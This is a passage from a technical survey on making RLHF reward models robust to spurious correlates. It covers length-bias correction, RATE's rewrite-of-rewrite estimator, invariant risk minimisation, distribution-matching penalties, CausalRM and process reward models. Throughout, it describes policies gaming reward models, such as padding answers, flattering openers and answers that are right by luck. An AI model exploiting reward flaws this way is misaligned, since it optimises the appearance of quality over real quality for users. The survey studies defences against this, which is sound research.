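CROME changes a constituent and lets some correlates change with it. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) instead starts from one known correlate, length. GPT-4o-mini wrote two kinds of variants from 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was longer. Some variants change the length but keep the content, for example by adding or cutting filler, and others change the content but keep the length, for example by replacing a fact.

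The first kind shows whether length decided a comparison. Suppose a reward model scores a long answer A above a short answer B. GPT-4o-mini shortens A to about the length of B, producing A′. If B now scores above A′, the preference has flipped, which suggests that A was ahead only because of its length. Kim and colleagues counted a pair as biased if more than half of its variants caused a flip, and 47% of the pairs were. They then trained the reward model on the flipped comparisons, with B as the winner, and on pairs in which an original answer beats a worse one of the same length.

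The diagnosis depends on A′ keeping everything of value in A. If A is longer because it has more information, shortening it may remove some of it, and B may then be the better answer. A classifier checked whether the variants kept their meaning, but it rejected fewer than 1% of them, so either the editing was very reliable or the check was lenient.

The retrained reward model no longer favoured length, but it was not much better at judging content. Its accuracy rose from 24.9% to 49.3% on human comparisons in which the preferred answer was clearly shorter, and from 48.6% to 50.6% on RewardBench, where guessing would give 50%. The policy's length-controlled win rate nevertheless rose from 19.0% to 37.2% and its raw win rate from 28.5% to 32.6%, while its answers became 45% shorter. Because the reward model was so close to chance, much of the improvement probably came from less padding.

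### Cancelling the rewriter's side effects

Both methods rely on a language model to change one thing at a time, but the global-warming example shows how hard this is. The upgrades for accuracy, completeness and clarity all add nearly the same explanation of how the gases trap heat. All five upgrades also delete the reference to the missing table.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, developed a correction for such side effects. Their aim is to measure how strongly a finished reward model responds to an attribute, rather than to train a new one. Let $y(1)$ and $y(0)$ be versions of an answer with and without the attribute that are otherwise identical. The target is the average treatment effect,

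$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y(1)) - R(x,y(0))\big].$$

Perfect versions are not available, so a language model produces approximate ones. Write $\text{Re}(y,w)$ for its rewrite of $y$ with the attribute switched on ($w=1$) or off ($w=0$). Comparing an answer with its rewrite would mix the effect of the attribute with the effect of everything else the rewriter changed. RATE therefore compares a rewrite with a *rewrite of that rewrite*. Omitting the prompt, the difference for each answer is

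$$\delta = \begin{cases} R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)) - R(\text{Re}(y,0)) & \text{if } y \text{ has the attribute},\\[2pt] R(\text{Re}(y,1)) - R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,1),0)) & \text{if it does not,}\end{cases}$$

and the estimate is the average of $\delta$ over all answers. The language model has edited both texts in each comparison, so any polish it habitually adds appears on both sides.

To test this, Reber and colleagues used film reviews and an attribute that should not matter, whether the review starts with a vowel. They planted typos only in reviews that did. One such review scored −7.6. When GPT-4o changed its opening, it also corrected the typos without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. Changing the opening back left the typos corrected and the score at −5.6. A second review, which started with a consonant and had no planted typos, scored −5.2, −5.2 and −5.1 at the same three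 stages. These two reviews give three estimates of the effect of starting with a vowel:

| Comparison | First review | Second review | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reviews with each other | – | – | −7.6 − (−5.2) = −2.4 |
| Original with rewrite | −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0 | −5.2 − (−5.2) = 0.0 | −1.0 |
| Rewrite with rewrite of rewrite | −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0.0 | −5.2 − (−5.1) = −0.1 | −0.05 |

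Over the whole collection, RATE's estimate stayed near zero however many typos they planted, while the other two moved further from zero.

Reber and colleagues prove that the errors cancel under two assumptions. The rewriter's side effects must follow the same distribution whether it adds or removes the attribute, and their effect on the score must simply add to that of the attribute. If $R_W$ is the part of the score that depends on the attribute and $R_\xi$ the part that depends on the side effects, then

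$$\mathbb{E}[\delta] = \big(R_W(1) + \mathbb{E}[R_\xi]\big) - \big(R_W(0) + \mathbb{E}[R_\xi]\big) = R_W(1) - R_W(0).$$

Correcting typos fits the first assumption, but changes in length often don't. Suppose making an answer more helpful adds 50 words and making it less helpful removes 50. Both comparisons then compare a longer helpful version with a shorter unhelpful one, so any points the model gives for length count as an effect of helpfulness, and rewriting a third time would not solve this.

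The same distinction applies to CROME, which compares originals with single rewrites. A side effect that occurs in every rewrite should largely cancel, because the rewrite wins when the oracle upgrades an answer and loses when it degrades one. Length doesn't cancel, because upgrading an answer tends to lengthen it and degrading one often shortens it, so the longer answer usually wins in both cases.

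When Reber and colleagues applied RATE to popular reward models, the estimated effect of length was much smaller than in a simple comparison of long and short answers. They infer that the reported bias towards length may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. That seems too strong as a general conclusion, since Fein and colleagues found biases in both directions using concise and verbose solutions to the same problems. RATE also measures only the kind of lengthening that GPT-4o produces when told to change nothing else, and a policy in training may lengthen answers in other ways.

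Some attributes don't suit rewriting. When GPT-4o had to make a neutral question about folding clothes positive and then negative again, it asked whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues say that judging whether a rewrite is good enough is ultimately subjective.

### When "causal" means what the oracle believes

Even if the rewriting were perfect, the qualities to rewrite would still have to be chosen. In CROME, an attribute counts as causal because the oracle listed it. The 2025 version of the paper described CROME as "grounded in" a causal model. The 2026 version describes it as only "inspired by" one, and the abstract adds that the attributes are causally relevant or that "the oracle deems to be" so.

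In the global-warming example, the winning answer claims that cleared land reflects less sunlight, but forests are usually darker than the fields that replace them, so clearing them typically makes the land reflect more. The oracle nevertheless treated this answer as the accurate version when it wrote a less accurate one. Training on this pair teaches the reward model to score a plausible error above an obvious one. The example also lists format as a causal attribute, although the paper's general framework gives formatting as an example of a spurious one. This is reasonable for a prompt that asks for a table, and it is possible because attributes are listed separately for each prompt.

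Srivastava and colleagues report three results relevant to the objection. First, CROME was more accurate on RewardBench than its own oracle used directly as a judge, by 87.9% to 85.0% with Gemini and 85.2% to 83.0% with the smaller Gemma 3. It therefore does more than copy the oracle's verdicts, though it could still inherit the oracle's standard of quality. Second, the two oracles' lists of five attributes had an average of 3.7 in common on a sample of 50 prompts, but both oracles are Google models and may share mistakes. Third, replacing the lists with emojis, length, formatting, fluency and grammatical voice clearly lowered accuracy, so the choice of attributes matters. The verification step cannot detect a bad choice because it only checks whether a rewrite changed the intended attribute.

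RewardBench cannot settle this either, because its labels also depend on a view of what is good. For example, it labels a refusal as the correct response to a request for help drafting a legal notice to a neighbour about a shared fence. CROME, RRM and the ordinary model all scored the answer that provided a draft higher, and many users would also prefer it.

In CROME's experiments, language models supplied the attributes, the rewrites and the checks, and GPT-4 had supplied UltraFeedback's original ratings. People could take over the attributes, since a list of five qualities is easy to read and correct. For 60,000 prompts, they would have to review 300,000 entries, or a sample of them.

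## Training a reward to hold across environments

CROME depends on a language model to decide which qualities make an answer good. Designers can also use a record of where each example came from. An *environment* is a source or condition of data, such as one website, one group of raters or one expert. Correlations may differ between environments. Suppose long answers usually win on one website and rarely on another, while accurate answers win equally often on both. This suggests that accuracy is safer to reward than length, and a training method could detect this difference even if nobody had thought of length beforehand.

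Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues turned this idea into a general method for prediction in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). They point out that researchers usually shuffle data from all sources before training, which destroys information about which correlations are stable.

### An effect that predicts better than the cause

Their main example has three variables:

$$X_1 = \varepsilon_1, \qquad Y = X_1 + \varepsilon_2, \qquad X_2 = Y + \varepsilon_3.$$

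$X_1$ causes $Y$, and $Y$ causes $X_2$. In the restaurant example, $X_1$ could be the taste of the food, $Y$ the quality of the dinner, and $X_2$ the queue at the door. The noise terms $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ have variance $s$, which differs between environments, and $\varepsilon_3$ always has variance 1.

The best linear prediction of $Y$ from both variables is

$$\hat Y = \frac{1}{1+s}\,X_1 + \frac{s}{1+s}\,X_2.$$

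When $s = 1$, the weights on $X_1$ and $X_2$ are both 0.5. When $s = 4$, they are 0.2 and 0.8, because $Y$ now varies more for reasons unrelated to $X_1$, while $X_2$ still follows $Y$ closely. The weight also changes when predicting from $X_2$ alone, from 0.67 to 0.89. Predicting from $X_1$ alone gives a weight of 1 in both environments.

Ordinary training on an equal mixture of the two environments gives weights of 0.29 on $X_1$ and 0.71 on $X_2$. If someone then raises $X_2$ by 10 without changing anything else, the prediction rises by 7.1 but $Y$ does not change. The same thing happens when the restaurant owner pays people to queue. A rule that uses only $X_1$ avoids this error.

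The rule that uses only $X_1$ is immune to interference with $X_2$, but it predicts worse when nobody interferes. Its average squared error is then 1 when $s = 1$ and 4 when $s = 4$, compared with 0.59 and 0.84 for the mixed rule.

### The objective and its penalty

Invariant risk minimisation divides a predictor into a representation $\Phi$, which turns the input into features, and a final rule $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. It looks for features on which one and the same rule is the best possible in every environment:

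$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\; \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \;\text{ for every environment } e,$$

where $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$. This is hard to solve because every constraint contains an optimisation problem of its own. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore let $\Phi$ make the whole prediction, fix $w$ at the number 1, and check only whether multiplying all predictions by a slightly different number would lower the loss:

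$$\min_{\Phi}\; \sum_{e} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\big\lVert \nabla_{w\,|\,w=1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\rVert^2 \Big].$$

The penalty is the squared slope of the loss at $w = 1$, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. In the example, the mixed rule's predictions are too large when $s = 1$, where the slope is 0.61, and too small when $s = 4$, where the slope is −0.61. The penalty is 0.37 in each environment.

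For a rule $aX_1 + bX_2$, the slope is zero when

$$s\,(a + 2b - a^2 - 2ab - 2b^2) = b^2.$$

The left side grows with $s$ unless the bracket is zero, so the equation can hold for two values of $s$ only if $b = 0$ and $a$ is 1 or 0. If $a = 1$, the rule uses $X_1$ correctly. If $a = 0$, it always predicts zero, which is invariant but useless, and the loss term in the objective rules it out. With data from only one environment, infinitely many rules satisfy the equation. When $s = 1$, for example, the rule with both weights equal to 0.5 satisfies it.

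### Rewards from several experts

In *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024) applied the method to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations of a task instead of preference pairs. Each expert's demonstrations form one environment. They assume that all the experts do the same task nearly as well as possible, but that each also has personal preferences, such as a favourite route. A reward learned from the pooled demonstrations may favour places that the expert who gave the most demonstrations happened to pass through.

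Their first algorithm is for small problems. It assumes that an expert produces a run $\xi$ with probability proportional to $e^{\psi^\top \varphi(\xi)}$, where a neural network computes the features $\varphi$ and the weights $\psi$ turn them into a reward. The invariance penalty for expert $e$ then takes a simple form:

$$\Big\lVert\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{runs of expert } e}[\varphi] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{runs the reward predicts}}[\varphi] \,\Big\rVert^2.$$

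If a feature appears much more in one expert's runs than in another's, no single reward can match both. Training lowers the penalty by changing the network to compute features that appear about equally in every expert's runs.

They tried this in a grid where experts walked from one corner to the opposite corner by three routes, one far more common in the data than the others. The learned reward overfitted to the recorded runs without the penalty, but took all three routes into account with it. In another grid, five groups of experts moved from left to right, and only the penalised reward rose towards the right, where the goal was. The evidence for both results is pictures of the learned rewards.

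Their second algorithm is for larger problems, in which nobody can compute the predicted runs exactly. It alternates between training a policy and training a classifier, the *discriminator*:

1. Run the policy and record its behaviour.
2. Train the discriminator to tell one expert's behaviour from the policy's, adding the invariance penalty for that expert to its loss.
3. Train the policy on a reward taken from the discriminator, which is high when behaviour looks like the expert's.
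4. Move on to the next expert and repeat.

To test the rewards, Ovinnikov and colleagues discarded the original policy, changed the physics of the simulation, and trained a new policy from scratch on the finished reward. This is stricter than scoring the original policy, because McKinney and colleagues showed that a policy can perform well even when its reward is faulty. The tests used five simulated walking or running robots and changed their body mass, joint range, motor range, or friction with the ground.

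The table shows scores on the true reward after changes to body mass, averaged over five repeats. The smoothness penalty, a standard technique, limits how sharply the discriminator's output can change with its input. It does not use the differences between experts.

| Robot | No penalty | Smoothness penalty | Invariance penalty | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 581 | 1,194 | 1,880 | 3,168 |
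| Walker2d | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 | 3,565 |
| Hopper | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 | 3,119 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,046 | 4,389 | 4,478 | 4,341 |
| Humanoid | 4,452 | 1,789 | 5,108 | 4,774 |

For Walker2d, Hopper and HalfCheetah, the smoothness penalty also produced most of the improvement, so the improvement may have little to do with invariance. Ant and Humanoid are better evidence for the method, although Ant's scores varied widely between repeats. Ovinnikov and colleagues also tested three versions of the reward-learning algorithm on each of the five robots under four kinds of change. The invariance penalty had the highest average score in 55 of these 60 combinations.

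Part of this advantage may come from tuning. The researchers chose the strength of the penalty separately for each robot, and tried four strengths of the invariance penalty but only two of the smoothness penalty. They think the method's main limitation is that it has no automatic way to choose the strength.

The robots' "experts" were also ready-made policies with a 30% chance at each step that random noise disturbed the action, rather than experts with different tastes. The experiment therefore contained no known correlate that was useful for one expert and misleading for another. It shows that the penalised rewards transfer better to new physics, but it doesn't show that removing correlates is the reason. The penalty would also have missed the feeding robot's error if every expert had approached the mouth from the front, because moving the spoon backwards along the head would have been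 right for all of them.

### Groups that nobody labelled

Preference data often lacks a useful record of its sources. In *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023) let the training process divide the data into groups. They also applied the constraint to the policy and left the reward model unchanged.

Reinforcement learning commonly uses a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward an answer will earn. Zheng and colleagues gave the critic an extra output that assigns each answer to one of two groups, and trained this output to make the groups' average returns as different as possible. The policy then maximises

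$$\text{average return} \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{Var}(R_1, R_2),$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the average returns of the two groups. If these are 4 and 2, their variance is 1. The policy can remove it by improving the weaker group or by neglecting the stronger one, but the first term favours improvement. Training alternates between finding the most unequal division and making the policy perform more equally across it. In practice the groups separated easy data, where reward rose quickly and fluctuated, from hard data, where it rose slowly and steadily.

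They also made the penalty for drifting from the reference policy larger for answers that were more likely to belong to the easy group. This leaves the policy freer to explore on hard prompts and restrains it on prompts where it already scores high and could start to exploit errors in the reward model.

They trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of a policy trained the usual way, with a fixed drift penalty. Each cell gives the shares of comparisons won and lost, and the rest were ties.

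| Prompts | Full method | Without the groups' variance term | Without the varying drift penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 40.4% and 25.9% | 31.1% and 30.1% | 35.2% and 28.5% |
| Requests for help | 29.5% and 6.7% | 23.4% and 19.5% | 24.6% and 9.2% |
| Summaries | 34.1% and 17.7% | 29.3% and 24.4% | 31.3% and 22.9% |

The variance term contributed more on all three kinds of prompt. Human judges gave similar verdicts on the full method. Against a policy trained with direct preference optimisation, however, the full method roughly tied on harmful requests, winning 29.6% of comparisons and losing 29.5%.

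The method also did well on unfamiliar text. After training on summaries of Reddit posts, it lost to a policy trained without a drift penalty in 12.8% of comparisons on news articles and 32.2% on Reddit posts. That policy is a weak baseline, since training without a drift penalty was unstable in some of the experiments.

Equal returns do not show that the reward depends on the right features, though. If a reward model gives padded answers an extra point on both easy and hard prompts, the policy can pad every answer and earn the same bonus in both groups, so the variance between them stays at zero. Zheng and colleagues' method is useful for making the policy treat the groups more evenly, but it does not check whether the reward model's scores are correct.

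### Using a suspected correlate to define the environments

A designer who already suspects a feature can use that feature to divide the data. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang and colleagues sort answers into bins by a feature such as length, and penalise the reward model when its scores have different distributions in different bins:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + \lambda \sum_{m,\,m'} \mathrm{MMD}\big(P_m(r),\, P_{m'}(r)\big).$$

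$P_m(r)$ is the distribution of scores in bin $m$. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two distributions are by finding the function, from a large family, whose average differs most between them, so it responds to differences in spread and shape as well as in the average score.

Matching distributions across bins treats each bin as an environment, but it differs from invariant risk minimisation, which requires the relation between features and outcome to be the same in every environment and lets the features themselves vary. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that matching distributions can enforce the wrong invariance. In their example, the spread of $X_1$, the true cause, changes with $s$, so a method that required equal distributions would reject it.

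Wang and colleagues tested two versions of the penalty. The *unconditional* version compares all answers in one bin with all answers in another, and the *conditional* version compares winners only with winners and losers only with losers.

Their test for flattery shows why this matters. They altered a set of questions and answers so that in 80% of pairs the winning answer began "Yes, you are right", and in the other 20% the losing answer did. A perfect reward model that gives every winner 1 point and every loser 0 would average 0.8 points on answers with the phrase, since 80% of them are winners, and 0.2 on answers without it. The unconditional version penalizes this difference even though the model ignores the phrase. To close the gap, the model would have to deduct 0.6 points for the phrase. Under the conditional version, there is no difference to penalize.

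Each trained policy, based on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, gave 50 answers to each test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, the flattering phrase appeared for 92.67% of prompts. The share fell to 62.64% with the unconditional penalty and 19.78% with the conditional one. It is unclear why the unconditional penalty reduced the share less, since by the reasoning above it should push harder against the phrase. The paper also describes the measure inconsistently, first as the phrase appearing in any of the 50 answers and then as the phrase appearing in all of them.

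The prompts limit what the test can show about flattery. In each, the user proposes an answer and expresses doubt, but the template specifies that the answer is correct, so "Yes, you are right" is true. The experiment shows that the penalty can weaken a habit of using a particular phrase. Fein and colleagues found that agreement with a user who is wrong is the harder problem.

In another experiment, the models classified reviews as positive or negative. Wang and colleagues altered the training data so that every positive review mentioned one concept, such as food in restaurant reviews. The table averages their results over three concepts per dataset. Accuracy is for reviews that mention the concept. Bias measures how far the concept shifts the model's prediction in either direction, so zero is best.

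| Reviews | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: unconditional | Accuracy: conditional | Bias: ordinary | Bias: unconditional | Bias: conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 70.1% | 97.7% | 98.6% | 13.9 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| IMDB | 73.9% | 88.0% | 57.6% | 18.2 | 11.7 | 6.2 |
| Amazon shoes | 67.0% | 65.3% | 82.4% | 9.9 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

The conditional penalty reduced bias the most on all three datasets. But on IMDB it lowered accuracy by 16 points, and accuracy also fell on reviews that didn't mention the concept. Comments on the acting or the music may help show whether a reviewer liked a film, in which case the penalty removed useful information along with the bias.

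The same loss can occur with length, as it did with the length-specific corrections, because the conditional penalty pushes the scores of long and short winners together even when the longer ones are better.

### Why equal scores are not enough

A designer wants the reward to have *counterfactual invariance*, meaning that an answer's score should stay the same when only the correlate changes. Checking this directly would require counterfactual pairs. Wang and colleagues avoid this requirement by enforcing a weaker condition, that scores are statistically independent of the correlate across the dataset. They acknowledge that independence is "merely a necessary condition" for counterfactual invariance.

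A reward model can still favor length when the penalty is zero. Suppose that long answers in the training data always have headings and short ones never do, and that the reward model adds 1 point for length and deducts 1 point for headings. The two effects cancel, so long and short answers get the same distribution of scores and the penalty is zero. A policy can then gain a point by writing long answers without headings. The penalty can't detect this flaw because the training data contains no such answers.

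Like the length corrections, the penalty also works only on a correlate that someone has named in advance.

### Splitting the representation in two

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to remove correlates without naming them. Their method, CausalRM, takes the list of numbers $h$ with which a language model represents a prompt and answer, and encodes it as two shorter lists. One, $z^c$, is meant to hold the causal factors, and the other, $z^n$, everything else. Four components shape the split:

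- A reward head computes the score from $z^c$ alone, and learns from preference pairs with the usual Bradley-Terry loss.
- An adversary tries to predict the preferred answer from $z^n$, while the encoder learns to make it fail.
- A decoder reconstructs $h$ from the two lists together, so that the encoder can't simply discard information.
- A bottleneck pulls both lists towards random noise, so that keeping any information has a cost.

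Together these give the objective

$$\min_{\text{encoder, heads}}\;\max_{\text{adversary}}\;\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}(z^c) + \lambda_1 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(z^c) + \lambda_2 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(z^n) + \lambda_3 \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 - \lambda_4 \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(z^n),$$

where $\hat h$ is the reconstruction and the two $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ terms measure how far each list is from pure noise.

To test the method, Yang and colleagues put "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 80% of winning answers and 20% of losing ones in a dialogue dataset. In the test data, the phrase appeared equally often in both. Training on the altered data instead of the original reduced an ordinary reward model's accuracy from 70.6% to 59.2%, while CausalRM's accuracy fell only from 72.3% to 70.6%.

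The gains were smaller on unaltered data. CausalRM raised average accuracy on maths problems outside the training distribution from 83.0% to 85.6%, but it did slightly worse than the ordinary reward model on the MATH dataset (58.4% against 60.2%). The policies benefited more. On maths problems like those in training, a policy trained with CausalRM gave the correct final answer 74.0% of the time, compared with 67.8% for one trained with the ordinary reward model and 66.9% before reinforcement learning.

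It is harder to explain why the method should separate constituents from correlates. The adversary removes from $z^n$ anything that helps to predict the label. The planted phrase helps, so the adversary pushes it out of $z^n$ and towards $z^c$, where the reward head can use it. The preference loss also encourages this. Only the bottleneck discourages it, and the bottleneck penalizes useful and misleading information alike.

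InfoRM, an earlier method that has the bottleneck but no split, lost only 4.0 points in the test with the planted phrase, which suggests that the bottleneck provides much of the factored method's robustness in that test. But the bottleneck alone did not protect the maths policy, whose accuracy fell to 48.0% after training with InfoRM. The factored method has good results, but because it treats all its data as a single environment, it does not guarantee that $z^c$ contains only causes.

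### How many environments it takes

Having several environments helps only if there are enough of them. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) calculated how many are needed in a simple model of classification. Each example has some features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment, and $d$ features whose relation to it varies. They assumed unlimited data from each of $E$ environments, so any failure would be due to the objective rather than to a lack of data.

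If the features combine linearly, the method finds the intended predictor when $E > d$. When $E \le d$, the predictor it finds relies on the unstable features, and some predictor that uses *only* unstable features has a lower training loss than the intended one. This problem doesn't arise in the earlier example because it has two environments and only one unstable variable.

Preference data would rarely be so convenient. The correlates mentioned so far include length, headings, lists, bold text, emojis, exclamation marks, politeness and stock opening phrases. If these eight varied separately, a designer would need at least nine environments for them, and more for the correlates that nobody has noticed.

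The problem is worse with non-linear features. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that some predictors are almost optimal under the penalised objective and almost identical to the intended predictor on the training data, yet behave like an ordinarily trained predictor in environments that differ enough from the training ones. If the correlations reverse, their accuracy is close to zero. The proof establishes only that such predictors exist, not that training will find one. Still, it means that a low penalty on the training environments is no evidence of safety elsewhere. This matters for learned rewards because optimising a policy against a reward tends to produce answers unlike those in the training data.

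Stability across environments is a useful sign that a feature is a constituent, but some correlates are also stable. If raters everywhere prefer long answers, length predicts the label in every environment, and adding more environments won't show that it is only a correlate. A method may also discard a constituent because its value depends on the task. For example, a method that treats summaries and creative writing as two environments may reject conciseness as unreliable.

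### What tests on text classifiers show

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) tested invariant risk minimisation on text under favourable conditions. The tasks were to classify book reviews as helpful or unhelpful, news articles by topic, and film descriptions as thriller or romance. A fixed language model, DistilBERT, turned each text into 768 numbers, and training adjusted only one linear layer on top.

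They planted correlates in three ways: by inserting words that depended on the label, by giving the label and the inserted words a hidden common cause, and by selecting which texts to keep. In the first case, the inserted word matched the label in 70% of texts in one training environment, 90% in the other, and none in the final test. These are the accuracies for that case.

| Task | Ordinary training, familiar data | Invariant training, familiar data | Ordinary training, correlation reversed | Invariant training, correlation reversed |
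|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book reviews | 81.4% | 75.8% | 11.7% | 67.2% |
| News topics | 81.0% | 76.9% | 41.7% | 79.8% |
| Film genres | 81.2% | 79.0% | 14.7% | 72.8% |

Across all nine combinations of task and correlate, invariant training gained between 6.9 and 58.1 points when the correlation was reversed, and lost between 2.2 and 11.7 points on familiar data. The method worked however the correlate had arisen, but it did no better than ordinary training when the environments did not differ. Small differences often helped, and larger ones tended to help more.

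These tests had one planted correlate, two environments and a linear model, which is close to the easy case in Rosenfeld and colleagues' theory. Grunenwald and colleagues recount that earlier results with naturally occurring environments were less encouraging. On WILDS, a large benchmark of real changes in data, the method had no consistent advantage over ordinary training. For judging whether one sentence follows from another, it helped little when researchers used genres of text as environments. It worked better when they constructed environments that differed in a known bias, which again requires someone to know the bias.

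In a more realistic test, Grunenwald and colleagues used short biographies to predict which of two professions a person had. Profession and gender were already correlated in the data, but they resampled it so that the typical gender for a profession appeared in 99% of cases in one environment and 80% in the other. When the correlation was reversed, average accuracy over ten pairs of professions was 43.4% with ordinary training and 78.8% with invariant training. For attorneys and paralegals, whose biographies are similar, invariant training raised accuracy from 8.4% to only 47.1%, still worse than guessing.

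They also inserted actors' names into film reviews. In training, Morgan Freeman usually appeared in positive reviews and Adam Sandler in negative ones. Unlike the inserted words in the first tests, these names may already have had good or bad associations in the language model.

| Training | Name matches the verdict | No name | Name contradicts the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.0% | 75.9% | 57.4% |
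| Invariant, $\lambda = 100$ | 72.6% | 71.6% | 67.1% |

The strong penalty made the classifier much less sensitive to the names, but it lowered accuracy by 4.3 points on reviews without names. A weaker penalty of $\lambda = 10$ gave the best accuracy over all test reviews, at 74.5%, compared with 73.9% for ordinary training and 70.4% for the strong penalty. Even with the weaker penalty, a contradictory name still lowered accuracy by nearly 15 points. Grunenwald and colleagues could see this trade-off because they knew which names to swap. The designer of a reward model with unknown correlates would have no such test for choosing $\lambda$, and on familiar data the strong penalty would look worse than ordinary training, at 73.3% against 75.5%.

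## Grading the steps of a solution instead of its answer

All the remedies so far give an answer a single score. When the answer is a chain of reasoning, designers can also score each step. This can help even in mathematics, where a program can check the final answer and length or flattery doesn't affect the result, because a correct final answer is only a correlate of sound reasoning.

Take this problem: an adult's ticket costs £12 and a child's ticket costs half as much, so how much do two adults and three children pay? Here is a solution that gets the right answer:

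1. Two adults pay 2 × £12 = £24.
2. A child's ticket costs £9.
3. The two children pay 2 × £9 = £18.
4. The total is £24 + £18 = £42.

A child's ticket costs £6 and there are three children, but a solution uses a price of £9 and two children. The two errors cancel because 2 × 9 equals 3 × 6. A reward for the final answer gives this solution full marks, and training then makes all four steps more likely, including the one with the wrong price. Such luck is rare in arithmetic but common when there are few possible answers, since a guess on a yes-or-no question is right half the time whatever argument comes before it.

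### Outcome and process reward models

An *outcome reward model* judges a whole solution and learns from whether its final answer is right. A *process reward model* scores each intermediate step. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained both kinds to make a prediction after every step $s_t$ of a solution to problem $x$:

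$$\text{outcome score} = P(\text{final answer right} \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_t),$$
$$\text{process score} = P(s_1, \dots, s_t \text{ all correct} \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_t).$$

In the ticket solution, an accurate outcome score would fall after step 2, because most continuations would include three children at £9 each and total £51. It would recover to nearly 1 after step 3, because £24 plus £18 is the right total. An accurate process score would fall at step 2 and stay low.

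### Where step labels come from

People can label the steps. Uesato and colleagues showed annotators a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked for the first step with a major mistake, meaning a step that was incorrect or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. The researchers counted every step before it as correct, and that step and all later ones as incorrect. Step 4 of the ticket solution therefore counts as incorrect even though its addition is right. Labeling is slow and takes some skill. After removing ambiguous problems and data from annotators who often disagreed with others, the researchers had 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

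If the designers know the right final answer, sampling can replace the annotators. *PRO-Step* (2026) names Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM as two methods that do this. A language model continues the solution several times from the end of a step, and a program counts how many continuations reach the right answer. If six out of eight do, the step gets a label of 0.75. According to *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), OmegaPRM uses divide and conquer to reduce the work. It tests the middle of the solution, then repeats the search in the half that contains the first error, so a 16-step solution needs about 4 tests instead of 16.

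Labels made this way measure whether a step leads to the right answer, which can differ from whether the step is correct. A wrong step gets a good label if the model usually corrects the error later, and a correct but difficult step gets a bad one if the model can't finish from there. In the ticket solution, nearly every continuation from step 3 reaches £42, so step 3 looks sound. The step labels can therefore still depend on the original correlate, a right final answer.

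Some methods label steps without using the right answer. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) had one language model write eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems and a larger one check every solution 16 times. They labeled each step by majority vote, trained process reward models on the labels, and tested them on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which experts marked the first error. The test's F1 score is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones. Training on the majority-vote labels gave a score of 67.5, compared with 63.9 for labels from a single check and 66.4 for labels from a verifier that had seen the right answer.

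The lead over the informed verifier is small. Rahman and colleagues explain it by their finding that a verifier who knows the answer tends to pass flawed steps when the final answer is right and fail sound steps when the final answer is wrong. On 788 steps that they labelled themselves, the votes matched their labels 89% of the time and single checks 76%.

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, went further and used no verdicts at all, only the probabilities that a language model assigns to a plus or minus sign after each step. If $p_t^+$ and $p_t^-$ are these probabilities, the score for a first error at step $j$ is

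$$\log p_j^- + \sum_{t<j} \log p_t^+.$$

Suppose the model gives the four steps of the ticket solution a plus sign with probabilities 0.95, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6. The probability that the first error is at step 2 is then 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, and the probability that the solution has no errors is 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6, or about 0.06. Gadetsky and colleagues trained a reward model to favour the error positions with the highest scores, judging many solutions together because the model is more reliable that way. The joint score could become very high when every solution in a batch was assigned an error at the same position, regardless of where the real errors were, so they had to correct for this.

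### Turning step scores into one number

Designers have to combine the step scores to rank whole solutions. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) defines a solution's score as the product of the probabilities that each step is correct. Other methods take the minimum, average or sum of the step scores. Length affects the score very differently under these rules, as three made-up solutions show.

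| Solution | Product | Minimum | Average | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 steps, all scored 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 3.8 |
| 12 steps, all scored 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 11.4 |
| 12 steps, one scored 0.10 and the rest 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 10.6 |

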